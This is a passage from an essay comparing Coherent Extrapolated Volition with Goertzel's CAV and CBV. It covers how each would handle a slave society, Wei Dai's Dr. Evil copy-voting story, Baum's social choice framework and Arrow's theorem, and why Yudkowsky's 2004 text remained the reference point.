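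This is a strong argument against fixing values permanently. It does less to show that an AI could find better ones, because Archimedes would also need some way to tell moral progress from mere change. Modern people judge the end of slavery by modern values and call it progress, but many Greeks would have called it decline. Bostrom and Yudkowsky acknowledge this problem and leave it unsolved. Their closing pages do not mention CEV, although it is one attempt at a strategy that Archimedes could have followed.

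### CAV in a slave society

CAV does not deliberately preserve the values of its time, so one test is whether its four criteria would have removed slavery. In a hypothetical ancient Greek city of 100 people, 70 are free and accept slavery, and 30 are enslaved and reject it. The example assumes that the machine counts everyone equally, which favors CAV, because a Greek builder might have left the enslaved people out.

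Requiring wishes to be logically consistent does not improve them much. "Nobody may own a citizen, but citizens may own foreigners" is a harsh rule with no contradiction in it. Consistency might help more in the United States of 1800, where many people declared that all men are created equal and also accepted slavery. But a machine could remove that contradiction either by abolishing slavery or, as some slaveholders did, by deciding that enslaved people did not count as men in the relevant sense.

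Choosing the goal set with the highest average similarity would permit slavery here. If only this question counts, a goal set that permits slavery conflicts with the views of 30 people out of 100, a mean distance of 0.3, while one that forbids it conflicts with the views of 70, a mean distance of 0.7.

Compactness favours abolition, because "nobody may own a person" is shorter than the same rule with an exception. But the penalty for the extra length would have to exceed 0.4, the difference between the two distances, to outweigh similarity. A penalty that large would also remove any other exception of the same length that 70 people supported and 30 opposed. The machine might then forbid lying even to spare somebody's feelings. It also might not choose the rule against ownership, since "whoever wins a war owns the losers" is short too.

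In a city that practices slavery, free citizens might believe that the people they enslave cannot govern themselves, or that the city would starve without slavery. A machine that weighed the evidence could conclude that these beliefs are false, and some citizens' support for slavery depends on them. Other citizens want slaves because slaves do their work for them, which is true, and no experiment would refute their view that this is a good enough reason to keep slaves.

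If 35 of the 70 citizens supported slavery only because of false beliefs, and the machine counted them as opponents, the result would reverse to 65 against slavery and 35 for it. However, CAV as Goertzel described it measures similarity to the views people actually hold, so the machine would still count all 70 as supporters. It would apply a separate penalty for poor evidence, and slavery would survive if the penalty was small.

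Goertzel could reply that CAV would follow the Greeks as they changed. If the machine repeated the process every ten years, slavery would disappear from its goals once enough people opposed it. But until then, a powerful AI would be carrying out the goals of a slave society. It might catch everyone who ran away and prevent every revolt. Enslaved people change a society's views partly through escape, revolt and argument, so CAV could slow the growth that Goertzel wanted to protect.

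CEV has more ways to reach abolition. It would correct the false beliefs before asking what people wanted, model owners and enslaved people learning and arguing together, and take account of the citizens' wish to be better people. But taking account of that wish could make matters worse. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* suggests that the Greeks would have asked a superintelligence to promote virtues such as a glorious death in battle. A citizen who became more like the person he wished to be might fight more fiercely and take more captives. Yudkowsky thought that extrapolation would bring out the good in human nature, but added, "I'm not sure about this part."

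### Halfway positions

Goertzel's bias towards correct beliefs would not always override people's preferences. This seems sensible for a man who visits a shrine every year because he believes it cured his daughter. The visits may matter to him for other reasons by now, and nobody gains if the AI closes the shrine. But if he wants to take other people's sick children there instead of to a hospital, his false belief could kill them. An AI would need to treat these cases differently, yet the bias as Goertzel stated it concerns evidence and does not mention harm.

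Goertzel's option of measuring people only in a reflective frame of mind would leave out Fred's wish to kill Steve if it came from a fit of rage, but not if Fred had hated Steve quietly for ten years.

Calm also does little to protect people from injustice that their society accepts. Aristotle was presumably in a reflective frame of mind when he wrote his careful defence of slavery. Enslaved people were the most likely to object in anger, and their anger would give the machine important evidence about their lives. If the machine waited until they were calm, it might record a milder objection.

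Goertzel thought it would surely be good to teach people to reflect on their goals before applying CAV, although this would not change CAV's definition. With enough teaching, CAV and CEV begin to overlap. The main difference is that people would do the reflecting themselves, so the AI would not have to predict the result. The teaching would also take years, and somebody would have to decide what to teach.

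CEV starts from improved wishes but moves closer to present ones, because the AI first asks Fred which of his desires it should count. If the present Fred answers, he can insist on including his love for Susie, which makes Goertzel's objection to the story much weaker. But he could also insist on his hatred of Steve. If an improved Fred answers, the present Fred has no say over how he is improved.

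Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating Fred's wishes in steps. The AI would start by asking what Fred would call wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, because asking what he would say if he were wiser requires a definition of wisdom first. It would then put the next question to this slightly wiser Fred, and keep track of how far he had moved from the original. Fred's own judgment would set the direction at each step. Even so, a long series of steps that each seem reasonable to the previous Fred could end somewhere the first Fred would hate. That change would be welcome if he began as a slave owner, but less so if he began as an abolitionist.

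### Correcting a belief or changing a value

A halfway position would be easier to defend if correcting people's beliefs were clearly distinct from changing their values. An AI could then correct beliefs freely and leave changes in values to the people themselves. Arbital gives three examples that show where this distinction is clear and where it blurs.

In the first, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she could see inside. This corrects only her belief about what is in the refrigerator, and she still wants a cold drink.

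In the second example, a man wants revenge on the Capulet family until a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations changes his mind. If he wanted revenge to make his city safer, the talk corrected a mistake about how to do that. If he wanted it for honour, he may have made no mistake about the consequences, and the talk changed his values by persuading him to care more about those consequences than about honour.

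The third person wants to outlaw green shoes and thinks he is acting out of goodness. When he sees a printout of his own emotions, he finds a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and changes his mind. Learning this fact about himself does not determine what he should do, since another man could read the same printout and decide that his bitterness was justified. The third person gave up his plan because he already disapproved of acting from bitterness, so the AI would be using one of his values to overrule another.

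A workable test is to ask what the wish was for. Fred wanted box A because he thought it held the diamond, so he would stop wanting the box if he stopped believing that. The test does not help with things people want for their own sake, which Yudkowsky called "terminal values". In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, he wrote that moral error and moral progress about these values were among the main reasons for his theory of ethics. He thought people can be wrong about what is ultimately good, much as they can miscount apples, and that an argument can help them see the mistake.

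That requires a different distinction, between valid arguments and arguments that "merely change our minds". Arbital's extreme example is a rotating spiral pattern that effectively hacks a human brain. Arbital proposes excluding such influences by conditions that people would themselves endorse. Almost everyone would reject the spiral, so the proposal works in that case. It is less clear what people would say about a gifted preacher, a frightening film or fifty years in the company of friends who all disagree with them. Someone who has been through one of these might approve of it, while someone who hasn't might call it manipulation.

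The blurred line is also a problem for Goertzel. A goal's meaning depends on the beliefs around it, so a machine that replaced a person's poorly supported beliefs would change what some of her goals meant, even if their wording stayed the same. CAV would probably change her goals much less than CEV would, but it would still change them.

### What evidence would bear on the dispute

Goertzel's guess that most people would be wary of extrapolation is the easiest claim to test. Researchers could describe a machine that acted on people's predicted future wishes and ask which decisions they would leave to it. Many people might accept its help with a small choice like the lemonade but not with a decision about marriage.

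Researchers could also test whether people endorse their improved views afterwards. Volunteers could spend six months learning and arguing about prison sentences, then say a year later whether they would have wanted an AI to act on their new views from the start. If many said no, that would be strong evidence against CEV, since its main justification is that people would approve of the result. A yes would be weaker evidence in its favour, because people tend to approve of whatever they now think. In the experiment with the swapped photographs, men defended a choice they had never made. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite experiments in which the smell of fresh bread or a faint bad smell affected people's moral judgements. Some findings of this kind have been hard to replicate, but the volunteers' surroundings might still influence what they endorse.

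A better experiment would give two groups the same facts and arguments, but in a different order and with different companions. If both groups reached similar views, that would support Yudkowsky's hope that extrapolated wishes converge. If they reached very different views and each was content with its own, that would support Goertzel's worry about the many possible Freds. A third group could read the conclusions and the reasons without the six months of study, and the share who agreed immediately would roughly measure what Yudkowsky called distance.

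No experiment can run for the fifty years that Yudkowsky imagined, but history provides a longer, messier record. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. Laws are an imperfect guide to what people want, but if French opinion had followed the same course, an AI that extrapolated the wishes of the French in 1794 by ten years would have concluded that they wanted slavery back, and by sixty years that they did not.

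## Whose wishes count, and whether they can be combined

Even with a perfect forecast of what every person would want in fifty years, an AI's builders would still have to decide whose wishes to include and how to combine billions of them into one set of goals. In 2010 Wei Dai, a member of the LessWrong forum, wrote a short story about a man who exploits the rule that everybody counts equally.

### Dr. Evil's copies

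The story is set in 2045, when the Singularity Institute has almost finished testing its Friendly AI and will start CEV in a week. Its rival, Dr. Evil, cannot build a competing AI in time, but he can scan his own brain and run copies of it on a computer, and he assumes that CEV will count each copy as a human being. He wants a trillion copies but has storage for only a few hundred. Since the copies share nearly all their data, he compresses them until a trillion fit. He also gives each one a unique experience so that the AI will not treat them all as one person.

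If every mind counted equally and one man made a trillion copies of himself, the copies would hold 99.3% of the weight alongside 7 billion other people. Far fewer would still give him a majority, since 14 billion copies would make up two thirds of the resulting 21 billion minds.

If Dr. Evil's copies made up two thirds of the population, the other 7 billion people could probably still stop the AI from making him ruler of the world if they strongly objected, because CEV does not simply follow the majority. But under the rules Yudkowsky first drafted, blocking an action takes less agreement than requesting one, so Dr. Evil could also stop the AI from doing anything for them. If he made a trillion copies, the rest of humanity would be only 0.7% of the population, and he could get what he wanted.

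Yudkowsky intended the people CEV starts with to be able to change who counts later. That offers no protection against Dr. Evil's copies, who would be the majority and could expel everyone else.

The attack also works on CAV, at least with most ways of averaging. Suppose 7 billion people agree with each other but disagree with Dr. Evil on 30 questions. With 14 billion copies of him, his gobs (his goals and beliefs taken together) has a mean distance of 10 from the population, while everyone else's has a mean distance of 20. CAV's preference for compactness could help him too, since "do what Dr. Evil says" is a very short description.

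CAV's builders could make the copies useless by minimising the largest distance, because a billion people who hold the same view are no further away than one person who holds it. But then Dr. Evil would not need copies, because the machine would settle on a gobs halfway between his and humanity's, just as it gave the musician half of the ten hours he wanted in the park.

In CBV, each person must accept that the blend keeps enough of their own view. If this means everyone, copies give Dr. Evil no extra power, since he can already block the result alone. If it means most people, 14 billion copies can supply most of the consent. They would also crowd the discussions, since about 79% of randomly formed groups of five would have a majority of Dr. Evils, and only one in 243 would have none. CBV has a partial defence, because a blend combines ideas and extra copies of Dr. Evil probably have no new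 ones to add.

Combining people's wishes can be tried on a smaller scale without brain scanners. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to gather people's values over the Internet, where one person can open thousands of accounts. For an AI that learns ethics from people in virtual worlds, they suggested giving more weight to people who are socially accepted, judged partly by how often others return to interact with them. An attacker could inflate this measure by having many accounts repeatedly interact with one another.

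### Repairing the count

Dai's readers proposed several repairs, and most of them ran into trouble within a reply or two.

- **Count similar minds together.** The AI could give a mind less weight the more it resembles minds it has already counted, so that all the Dr. Evils would count for slightly more than one person. But ordinary people who agree also resemble one another. A reader compared this to an election with one vote per party, in which a crank movement would have almost as much influence as the Democrats.
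- **Weight minds by computing time.** A trillion copies on one small computer would think very slowly, so they would count for little. The reader who suggested this conceded that it would still favour people who could afford more computers.
- **Use an earlier census.** The AI could count only the people alive in, say, 2000. But some groups grew faster than others between 1900 and 2000, and it is hard to say why their gains should count and Dr. Evil's should not.
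- **Count every possible human.** Copying cannot add to the number of possible people. But the AI would need a definition of "human" that covers minds that have never existed. If it counted every mind close enough to a typical human, whoever chose the typical human would control the result, and if it found the typical human by averaging the living, Dr. Evil could shift the average.
- **Let philosophers decide.** The AI could first extrapolate a small group of moral philosophers and ask them how to treat the copies. Another reader proposed, sarcastically, a still smaller group to choose the philosophers.

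Other readers doubted that Dr. Evil's plan would work, because he might stop being evil once the AI extrapolated him, or his copies might quarrel over which of them should be in charge. Both are possible, but neither would stop a fanatic who wants the whole world to follow his religion and does not care which copy is in charge.

The problem can also arise without bad intentions. One reader imagined a scientist who copies himself trillions of times to test different hypotheses and plans to merge the copies afterwards. If the AI takes its count before he merges them, he outvotes humanity.

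A few readers were willing to accept the result. One argued that if most conscious beings are Dr. Evils, then it really is important to give Dr. Evil what he wants. Someone else wanted the AI to commit in advance to killing the clones of anyone who tried this, because the threat would deter the attempt and increase total utility. But the clones would hold more than 99% of that total, which raised the question of whose utility the threat would increase.

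Dai wrote the story because he suspected that preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, was seriously wrong. He thought CEV depended on preference utilitarianism. A reader objected that CEV is not a moral theory, and that preference utilitarianism is the kind of answer it might produce. Dai replied that the two share the principles of giving people what they want instead of what you think is good for them, and of giving each individual equal weight when they want different things.

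Dai's reply is convincing as an attack, because a procedure that leaves every moral question open may still have to count people before it starts. But moral views that don't rely on preferences face the same difficulty. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure must also decide whether a trillion happy copies of one person matter a trillion times as much as the original.

### Extrapolating one person

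Builders could avoid counting people by extrapolating just one person's wishes. A participant in the discussion of Dai's story asked why anyone would combine preferences at all, except under pressure from others. If you care about other people, an AI that follows your extrapolated wishes will look after them exactly as much as you would want, and it will fully meet any obligations you believe you have to them.

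If Maria would decide, on reflection, that everyone's happiness matters as much as her own, her AI would treat everyone equally. It would also ignore Dr. Evil's copies if she thought they should not count, so nobody would have to think of a rule about copies beforehand. A participant in a later debate argued similarly that if you join a group with ten people whose values are irreconcilable with yours, the group's CEV may horrify you, whereas your own CEV already gives their wishes as much weight as you think they deserve.

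There is also a selfless reason to include other people. Someone who wants to do sums correctly but makes mistakes can learn from watching many people do them, because different people make different mistakes. Similarly, a person who wants to know what is really good might want the AI to study everybody's mind, not only hers. The reader who suggested this argument believed that his extrapolated self would notice it if it was sound, and could consult the other minds then.

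Some people wanted to extrapolate the values of a small group instead, such as the team that builds the AI. The idea came up in a 2012 LessWrong debate about a post by Phil Goetz, who thought that many human values were too horrifying to preserve. One participant expected the team's extrapolated values to be much like humanity's but thought that starting with the team was safer. Another replied that if the two sets of values were so alike, starting with humanity would be just as safe. The first participant answered that the AI would have to behave decently while it was still working out how to extrapolate anybody's values, and that a bad starting point could be disastrous even if both starting points led to the same result in theory.

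Yudkowsky objected to all such proposals as unfair. He wrote that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who had solved the technical problems and sincerely did not want to ruin the future. They would reject advice to build an AI for atheists, just as he would reject advice to build one that obeyed the Qur'an. Each side could only give advice that it would also follow. He thought both would recommend extrapolating people far enough to correct their deepest errors, and including everyone in the world.

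This is a good argument to put to people who want to be fair, or who are unsure they will be the ones to build the AI. It has less force for a team that is confident of winning. But Yudkowsky also made the practical argument that builders should not give others a reason to fight over the starting conditions. If each team planned to extrapolate only its own members, every other team would have a strong motive to get there first.

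Maria's example also makes the one-person version look better than it is, because she happens to be fair. Nobody, including Maria, could be sure of her fairness in advance. Dr. Evil would also find the argument for extrapolating one person just as persuasive. Roko Mijic suggested a compromise in which people's wishes would count in proportion to geopolitical power, in case major governments became involved. Dai was sympathetic, but he reported that Yudkowsky firmly opposed unequal weights.

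### Conflict within one person

One person's wishes may need combining too. In the 2012 debate, a participant who called himself Dave said his mind was more like an alliance than a single agent. Its members usually keep promises made by earlier ruling coalitions, because breaking them would damage their credibility. He doubted the alliance would last if one part of him could impose its values on the whole world. He compared this to the United States joining a world government, which might prompt Montana to secede.

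His opponent replied that he had already decided which parts of himself he endorsed, and wanted the AI to extrapolate only those. That seems reasonable, but it means he had settled whose wishes count by excluding the other parts of himself. In an early discussion elsewhere, utilitarians raised the same difficulty. Even for one person, there could be thousands of ways to weigh conflicting impulses, and the programmers would have to pick one.

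Even if a person is perfectly consistent, the AI may not know exactly what she wants. A commenter on Dai's story imagined an AI that must maximise a utility function written inside a sealed envelope. The envelope is equally likely to contain function A or function B, and the two favour different actions. To choose, the AI has to compare a gain on A's scale with a loss on B's, which is the same problem as comparing the feelings of two people.

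### Whether improved wishes would agree

CEV can act only if extrapolated wishes agree on something. Goertzel and Pitt saw "no strong basis to believe" that they would. They pointed out that equally intelligent people can have very different ethics because they had their experiences in a different order and learned different rules of social life as children. For example, one girl's parents might have settled quarrels by asking who started them, while another girl's parents asked who was hurt. Even if both girls became judges and read the same books, one might still care more about blame and the other about harm.

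Goertzel and Pitt's doubt would remain even if the AI could foresee the future exactly, whereas Hibbard's came from the number of possible futures an AI would have to consider. They also doubted that, if everyone's wishes did converge, the result would reflect human needs in a way people could understand.

In the 2012 debate, one participant distinguished two claims that people often confused. The strong claim is that every living person's extrapolated wishes are identical. The weaker claim is that they overlap, meaning that if E(p) is the set of things person p would want on reflection, the intersection of E(p) over all living people is not empty.

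The weaker claim is more plausible, but each additional person can shrink the overlap and can never enlarge it. Suppose Ana would want peace, public parks and hunting, Ben would want peace and hunting, and Cleo would want peace and parks. They share only peace. If Dan would reject peace because he would miss the glory of war, the four of them share nothing. One participant expected so little overlap across humanity that the builders would choose to extrapolate fewer people so that the AI had something to act on. Another thought there would be no overlap at all, because a psychopath would remain one even with perfect information.

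Others were more hopeful, arguing that many cruel attitudes rest on fear or on false beliefs, such as the belief that a god has commanded them, and would disappear as people learned more. A sceptic replied that anyone who felt sure that extrapolated humanity would reject persecution should be nearly as willing to let the programmers forbid it from the start. The person he was arguing with was not willing, because he was not that certain of any of his own beliefs. This was honest, but it also shows that he had little basis for predicting that transhumanism, roughly his own outlook, would do better under CEV than religion.

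LessWrong readers raised similar doubts in a 2010 thread that collected criticisms of CEV. One listed slavery, abortion, regional independence, taxation and women's clothing as disputes that better reasoning would not settle. Another saw a problem with making people wiser before asking them what they want, because one person might send someone to LessWrong to become wiser while another might send her to church, and the AI would have to judge between them.

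A third reader proposed a cautious solution in which the AI would try every consistent way of extrapolating people's wishes and act only where all of these methods gave the same answer. He guessed that this might amount to protecting humanity from extinction and otherwise leaving it alone. Many people would be glad of that even if CEV achieved nothing else.

### How much agreement to require

If complete agreement is too much to expect, the builders have to decide how much is enough. A participant in the 2012 debate described the dilemma. If the AI needs very broad agreement to act, a minority who think death is good for people could stop it from ending death. If it needs less, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1% "for fun and profit", and CEV would not prevent it.

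No single threshold of agreement can protect small groups from the majority without also letting them block benefits to everyone else. If the AI acts whenever at least 99% of eight billion people agree, any group of more than 80 million can block a cure for ageing, and any group of 80 million or fewer cannot protect itself from the rest. If the threshold rises to 99.99%, both figures fall to 800,000. A group obstructs others and protects itself in the same way, by withholding agreement, so a rule that only counts people cannot allow one without the other.

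The programmers would have to set the first threshold themselves. Later runs of CEV might change it, but this also worried the participant who raised the dilemma, because the threshold could drift too high, leaving the AI unable to do anything, or too low, leaving it with no prohibitions.

Yudkowsky's idea of making vetoes easier than instructions helps a persecuted 1% of people, since killing them would require an instruction. But it also helps a minority who want to keep death block efforts to end it.

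Giving more weight to strong feelings could separate the two cases, because the victims of a massacre would object far more strongly than the majority would want it. If each of the 99% would gain one unit of satisfaction, the AI would forbid the massacre as long as each victim would lose more than 99 units. A loss that large is plausible, but people's safety would then depend on a measurement, and the required loss rises to 999 units if the victims are only 0.1% of the population. People who believe that death gives life its meaning may also feel very strongly about it.

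Another participant hoped that nearly everyone would agree on a principle of leaving others alone. This works well for ageing, because people who want to grow old and die could do so while others took the cure. But the principle is less likely to win general agreement, because many people want to convert others or control how they live. It also fails when people care about what happens to strangers. Someone who cannot bear the thought of torture will not be satisfied by an arrangement that gives torturers their own planet.

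An AI that protected everyone from interference would also have to watch everyone. The participants worried that a future mind large enough to simulate a human population could torture people inside its own thoughts. To prevent this, the AI would need to inspect those thoughts. One participant suggested sending a robot to examine the mind, report only whether it was safe, and then destroy itself.

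### Standing, measurement and aggregation

These disputes fall into a pattern that Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, set out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued that the designers of any AI that takes its values from society must decide who has standing, meaning whose views to include, how to measure those views, and how to aggregate them into one. Baum found that the literature on CEV had hardly discussed social choice, the field that covers these decisions, apart from a brief passage in Tarleton's paper.

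He also argued that designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because they determine how the AI would decide. Women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them, and a different starting electorate might have done so sooner.

Baum did not discuss CAV or CBV, but his three decisions also apply to them. The table compares the three proposals and also shows the effect of Dr. Evil's copies.

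| Decision | CEV | CAV | CBV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Humans alive at the start, who may admit others later | Whatever population the builders choose | Those who join the discussion or must approve its result |
| Measurement | A model of each mind, extrapolated to better conditions | Present goals and beliefs, from brain scans or questions | People speak for themselves |
| Aggregation | Acts on strong agreement without strong opposition | Picks the set that best combines closeness, consistency, brevity and evidence | People create a blend that each accepts |
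| Effect of 14 billion copies | They can block action | They usually win | None if everyone must agree, but large if most people's consent is enough |

Deciding who has standing, meaning whose values the AI should count, is difficult even without copied brains. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and Baum noted that leaving children out could bias an AI's values, since young people tend, for instance, to be more accepting of gay people. Including future generations is harder still, because there may be vastly more of them than of us and we can't ask them what they want. If the AI counts only living people, it may let them use up resources that later generations will need.

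Animals raise the question most sharply. Baum imagined robots that run factory farms. If the robots learned their values only from people, they might treat the animals worse than human farmhands do, because they would lack the farmhands' empathy. If they also learned from the animals, they might treat the animals better, or even conclude that they should free them. CBV could include animals only if somebody spoke for them. CAV's builders could try to infer animals' goals from their behaviour, whereas CEV would let extrapolated humans decide whether to include animals.

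One participant in the early discussion among utilitarians went further, suggesting that an AI could promote what all biological life would become if it flourished. He considered this no vaguer than CEV. But he would not have welcomed it, because he cared most about reducing suffering and feared that humans would spread wild animals, and their suffering, to other planets.

Advanced AIs might deserve standing too, but including them would make Dr. Evil's trick possible again, because anyone can copy software. Baum thought it arguably unjust to exclude them just because they would outnumber humans, and compared this to white South Africans denying the vote to the black majority. But if they all had an equal vote, they could control the result, a dilemma he left open.

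How people's values are measured can matter as much as whose values count. Baum cited a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, which found discount rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, people care more about next year's gains than this year's, while at an infinite rate they do not care about the future at all. Some of the variation reflected differences in what was at stake, but much of it seemed to come from the method of measurement. This is a serious problem for CAV, because a questionnaire and a record of behaviour could lead it to different conclusions about what the same person values.

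CEV is meant to find a better version of each person, which helps only if thinking longer improves people's views. Baum gave the philosopher David Benatar as a counterexample. After careful thought, Benatar concluded that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. He presumably did not believe this before he took up philosophy. Baum may be right that most people's common sense is better on this point. His example also shows how hard it is to judge an extrapolation without relying on present views, and CEV's supporters want to avoid relying on them.

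Baum thought that designers could impose their own views less by consulting society, but could not avoid imposing them entirely. In his opinion, the choice between consulting society and programming a moral theory may matter less than who counts. A utilitarian machine that includes future generations might act much like a social choice machine that includes them, and quite unlike a utilitarian machine that leaves them out.

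### What the theorems rule out

Social choice theory, the study of how to derive group decisions from individual views, has a reputation for proving that fair combination is impossible. Its results are narrower than that. Baum began with a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a town has one empty plot and three residents to decide what to build on it. Their rankings are:

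- Xavier: school, park, clinic.
- Yasmin: park, clinic, school.
- Zoe: clinic, school, park.

Two of the three prefer the school to the park, two prefer the park to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the school, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the town votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides what the town builds.

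Requiring a larger majority does not always remove the circle. For example, 100 people might rank 100 options by following the same list, each starting one place further along than the person before and returning to the top after the last option. Then 99 people prefer the first option to the second, 99 prefer the second to the third, and so on until 99 prefer the hundredth to the first. An AI that followed every preference with 99% support would have no best option to choose.

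In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He asked for a rule that works for every possible set of individual rankings and never produces a circle. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and no one person should always get their way. Arrow showed that no rule meets all of these conditions.

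The theorem does not apply if people's rankings follow certain patterns. In the dispute about music in the park, each neighbour has a favourite number of hours and likes a number less the further it is from that favourite. With preferences like these and an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative, and there are no circles. Extrapolation might make people's wishes follow such a pattern, but nobody has shown that it would.

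The theorem also applies only to rankings, so a rule that uses the strength of people's preferences can escape it. Yudkowsky took this approach when he let a strong minority outweigh a weak majority. But the AI then needs a common scale for different people's preferences. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee by one unit and Bill prefers coffee to tea by one unit. If the AI multiplies all of Bill's numbers by three, coffee wins, although the new numbers describe his choices equally well. Baum added a harder case, in which one person thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. If both refuse any trade-off, their preferences are infinitely strong and opposed. The AI could cap their strength, but that would misrepresent them both.

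CEV can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result by declining to rank some options. A rule that acts only on unanimous preferences satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions, but it often leaves the AI with nothing to do. CAV always produces an answer, but it violates the condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on other options, because it scores each set of goals and beliefs as a whole. A change in people's views on one subject could alter the most compact description and so affect the result on another.

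CBV avoids the theorem differently, by letting people talk to each other and so change the options and their rankings, both of which Arrow took as given. Xavier, Yasmin and Zoe might agree on a small school with a clinic on the ground floor and a playground that opens to everyone after lessons. If the plot is too small for that and none of them changes their mind, they still face the problem of Condorcet's circle.

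## Why the 2004 text stayed the reference point

After 2012, people who wrote about giving an AI humanity's considered wishes kept returning to Yudkowsky's essay and rarely mentioned Goertzel's variants. Nobody seems to have published citation counts comparing the three proposals, so the evidence comes from individual cases. These all fit the pattern, but they don't show how much more often Yudkowsky's essay was cited.

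### The record after 2012

Nick Bostrom took CEV to a much wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He explained the proposal, gave arguments for it, and compared it with telling an AI to do whatever is morally right. A LessWrong group that read the book over the following months spent a week on CEV.

The most striking case is Baum, who did not mention CAV even though he was writing about how an AI could combine many people's values and knew the literature on CEV. Cox did not mention CBV either, although the title of his paper echoes Goertzel and Pitt's. Critics who doubt that humans share a moral core, or who want an AI to have a minimum set of fixed values, also direct their objections at CEV.

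LessWrong's wiki has an entry for each variant, but its editors explain both by contrast with CEV. They introduce *Coherent Aggregated Volition* as one of Goertzel's responses to Yudkowsky, and they credit CBV to Goertzel without mentioning Pitt. Editors last updated the Alignment Forum's entry on *Coherent Aggregated Volition* in September 2020. A personal online bibliography also summarizes *Coherent Aggregated Volition* by contrast with CEV. Yudkowsky did not mention Goertzel or either variant when he restated CEV on Arbital. Goertzel's original post has 34 comments, and the most recent ones are spam.

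Goertzel himself seems to have dropped the variants. His 2024 paper on metagoals concerned the stability of an AI's goals. In *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, he starts with a question about meditation, asking how a mind can accept reality as fundamentally fine and still work hard to reduce suffering. His answer draws on paraconsistency, a kind of logic that tolerates contradictions, whereas CAV listed logical consistency as its first criterion. *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira* is a long debate, published by Shapira, whose chapter headings cover stable goals and Goertzel's view that alignment is "just good parenting". No heading names CEV, CAV or CBV, but headings are thin evidence, and he may have mentioned one of them in passing.

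### Goertzel and the institute in 2012

Goertzel was an adviser to the Singularity Institute, according to the introduction to *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011). He also had a good opportunity to present his variants to the institute, because he debated AI in public with its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, from January to May 2012, and the paper containing CBV came out that February.

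Neither Muehlhauser nor Goertzel mentions CAV or CBV in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). CEV comes up once, when Goertzel complains that a new introductory paper from the institute avoids its most distinctive positions. He lists CEV among them, then turns to the one that bothers him most.

Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that an advanced AI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness is almost certain to kill everyone. Anna Salamon of the institute had defended it in 2010 as a guest lecturer in his class at Rutgers University, arguing that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost never be friendly to humans. Goertzel replied that nobody proposed to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AI a roughly human-like design and friendly-looking goals, then raise it with care and bring it into society. By his account, Salamon then argued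 that some risk remained, so people should be careful. Muehlhauser conceded that many people at the institute held the Scary Idea and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction.

To show that he worked on safety, Goertzel named two other ideas. GOLEM was his design for keeping an AI's goals stable. The "AI Nanny" would be somewhat smarter than people, would not radically rewrite itself, and could give humanity extra time.

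Muehlhauser came closer to the subject of CEV in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). He wrote that a superhuman AI would almost certainly pursue something other than what humans want, because what they want is complex and they are confused about it. Goertzel replied that "optimizing" might not be a useful description of what such a mind does, and did not offer CAV or CBV as a way to reduce the confusion about what humans want. Muehlhauser then ended the exchange, saying it had reached diminishing returns.

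Yudkowsky came closest to replying in 2010, when he complained about Goertzel's description of provably Friendly AI, but he did not discuss CAV. He seems not to have replied to either variant later. His silence is weak evidence of his opinion, since he may have thought the variants wrong, unimportant, or too close to his own idea to need an answer.

The dialogue did not improve Goertzel's standing on LessWrong. He had written that a goal such as turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse was "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and that he strongly suspected precognition was real. One reader said the exchange had made him doubt that Goertzel was a careful thinker about AI. Another partly defended him, arguing that LessWrong readers pictured every AI as a computer program without defending that view, while Goertzel pictured some as persons. Goertzel's reputation may have put some readers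 there off his variants after 2012. It cannot explain why the 2004 text stayed the reference point in the two years before the dialogue, and it probably did not matter much to academics such as Baum.

### An informal essay with an institute behind it

A simpler explanation is that the variants never had a proper publication of their own. Goertzel called *Coherent Aggregated Volition* "just a blog post" that sketched an idea, and he seems never to have published the longer write-up he had in mind. Goertzel and Pitt put CBV inside the sixth of nine suggestions and did not name it in their abstract.

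When a LessWrong user posted a link to the paper, the commenters didn't discuss CBV either. They discussed whether governments could regulate AI as they had once tried to restrict cryptography. One, who had worried that a cosmic ray might flip a bit in an AI's memory and turn it evil, suggested that a community could define goodness together and record its members' reputation points in a ledger like Bitcoin's. Members would have to spend points to change the AI's goals, with the most important goals needing the most points. Like CBV, this scheme would turn many people's values into an AI's goals, but nobody compared the two.

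The 2004 essay on CEV was also informal. Yudkowsky first published it on a wiki and expected it to be out of date by late June 2004. CBV appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, so if formal publication had determined which text became the reference point, CBV should have done better than CEV.

The work done to promote the essay after publication probably mattered more. The institute reissued it as a typeset document with a suggested citation. Tarleton then explained the idea to machine ethicists, and Muehlhauser and Helm linked it to moral philosophy. By the time Bostrom wrote his book, a scholar could cite a stable text and several papers about it. Goertzel's variants had no institute behind them, and little besides the wiki entries explained them to new readers.

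Tarleton also kept Yudkowsky's name for the proposal, though he was addressing a different audience, stressed a different feature, and could have given the meta-level approach a name of his own. Readers who learned the idea from him would go on to write about it as CEV. Baum's paper is consistent with this, since it treats Tarleton's paper as part of the literature on CEV. However, the effect of the name is hard to separate from the effect of the institute's support, because Tarleton was writing for the institute.

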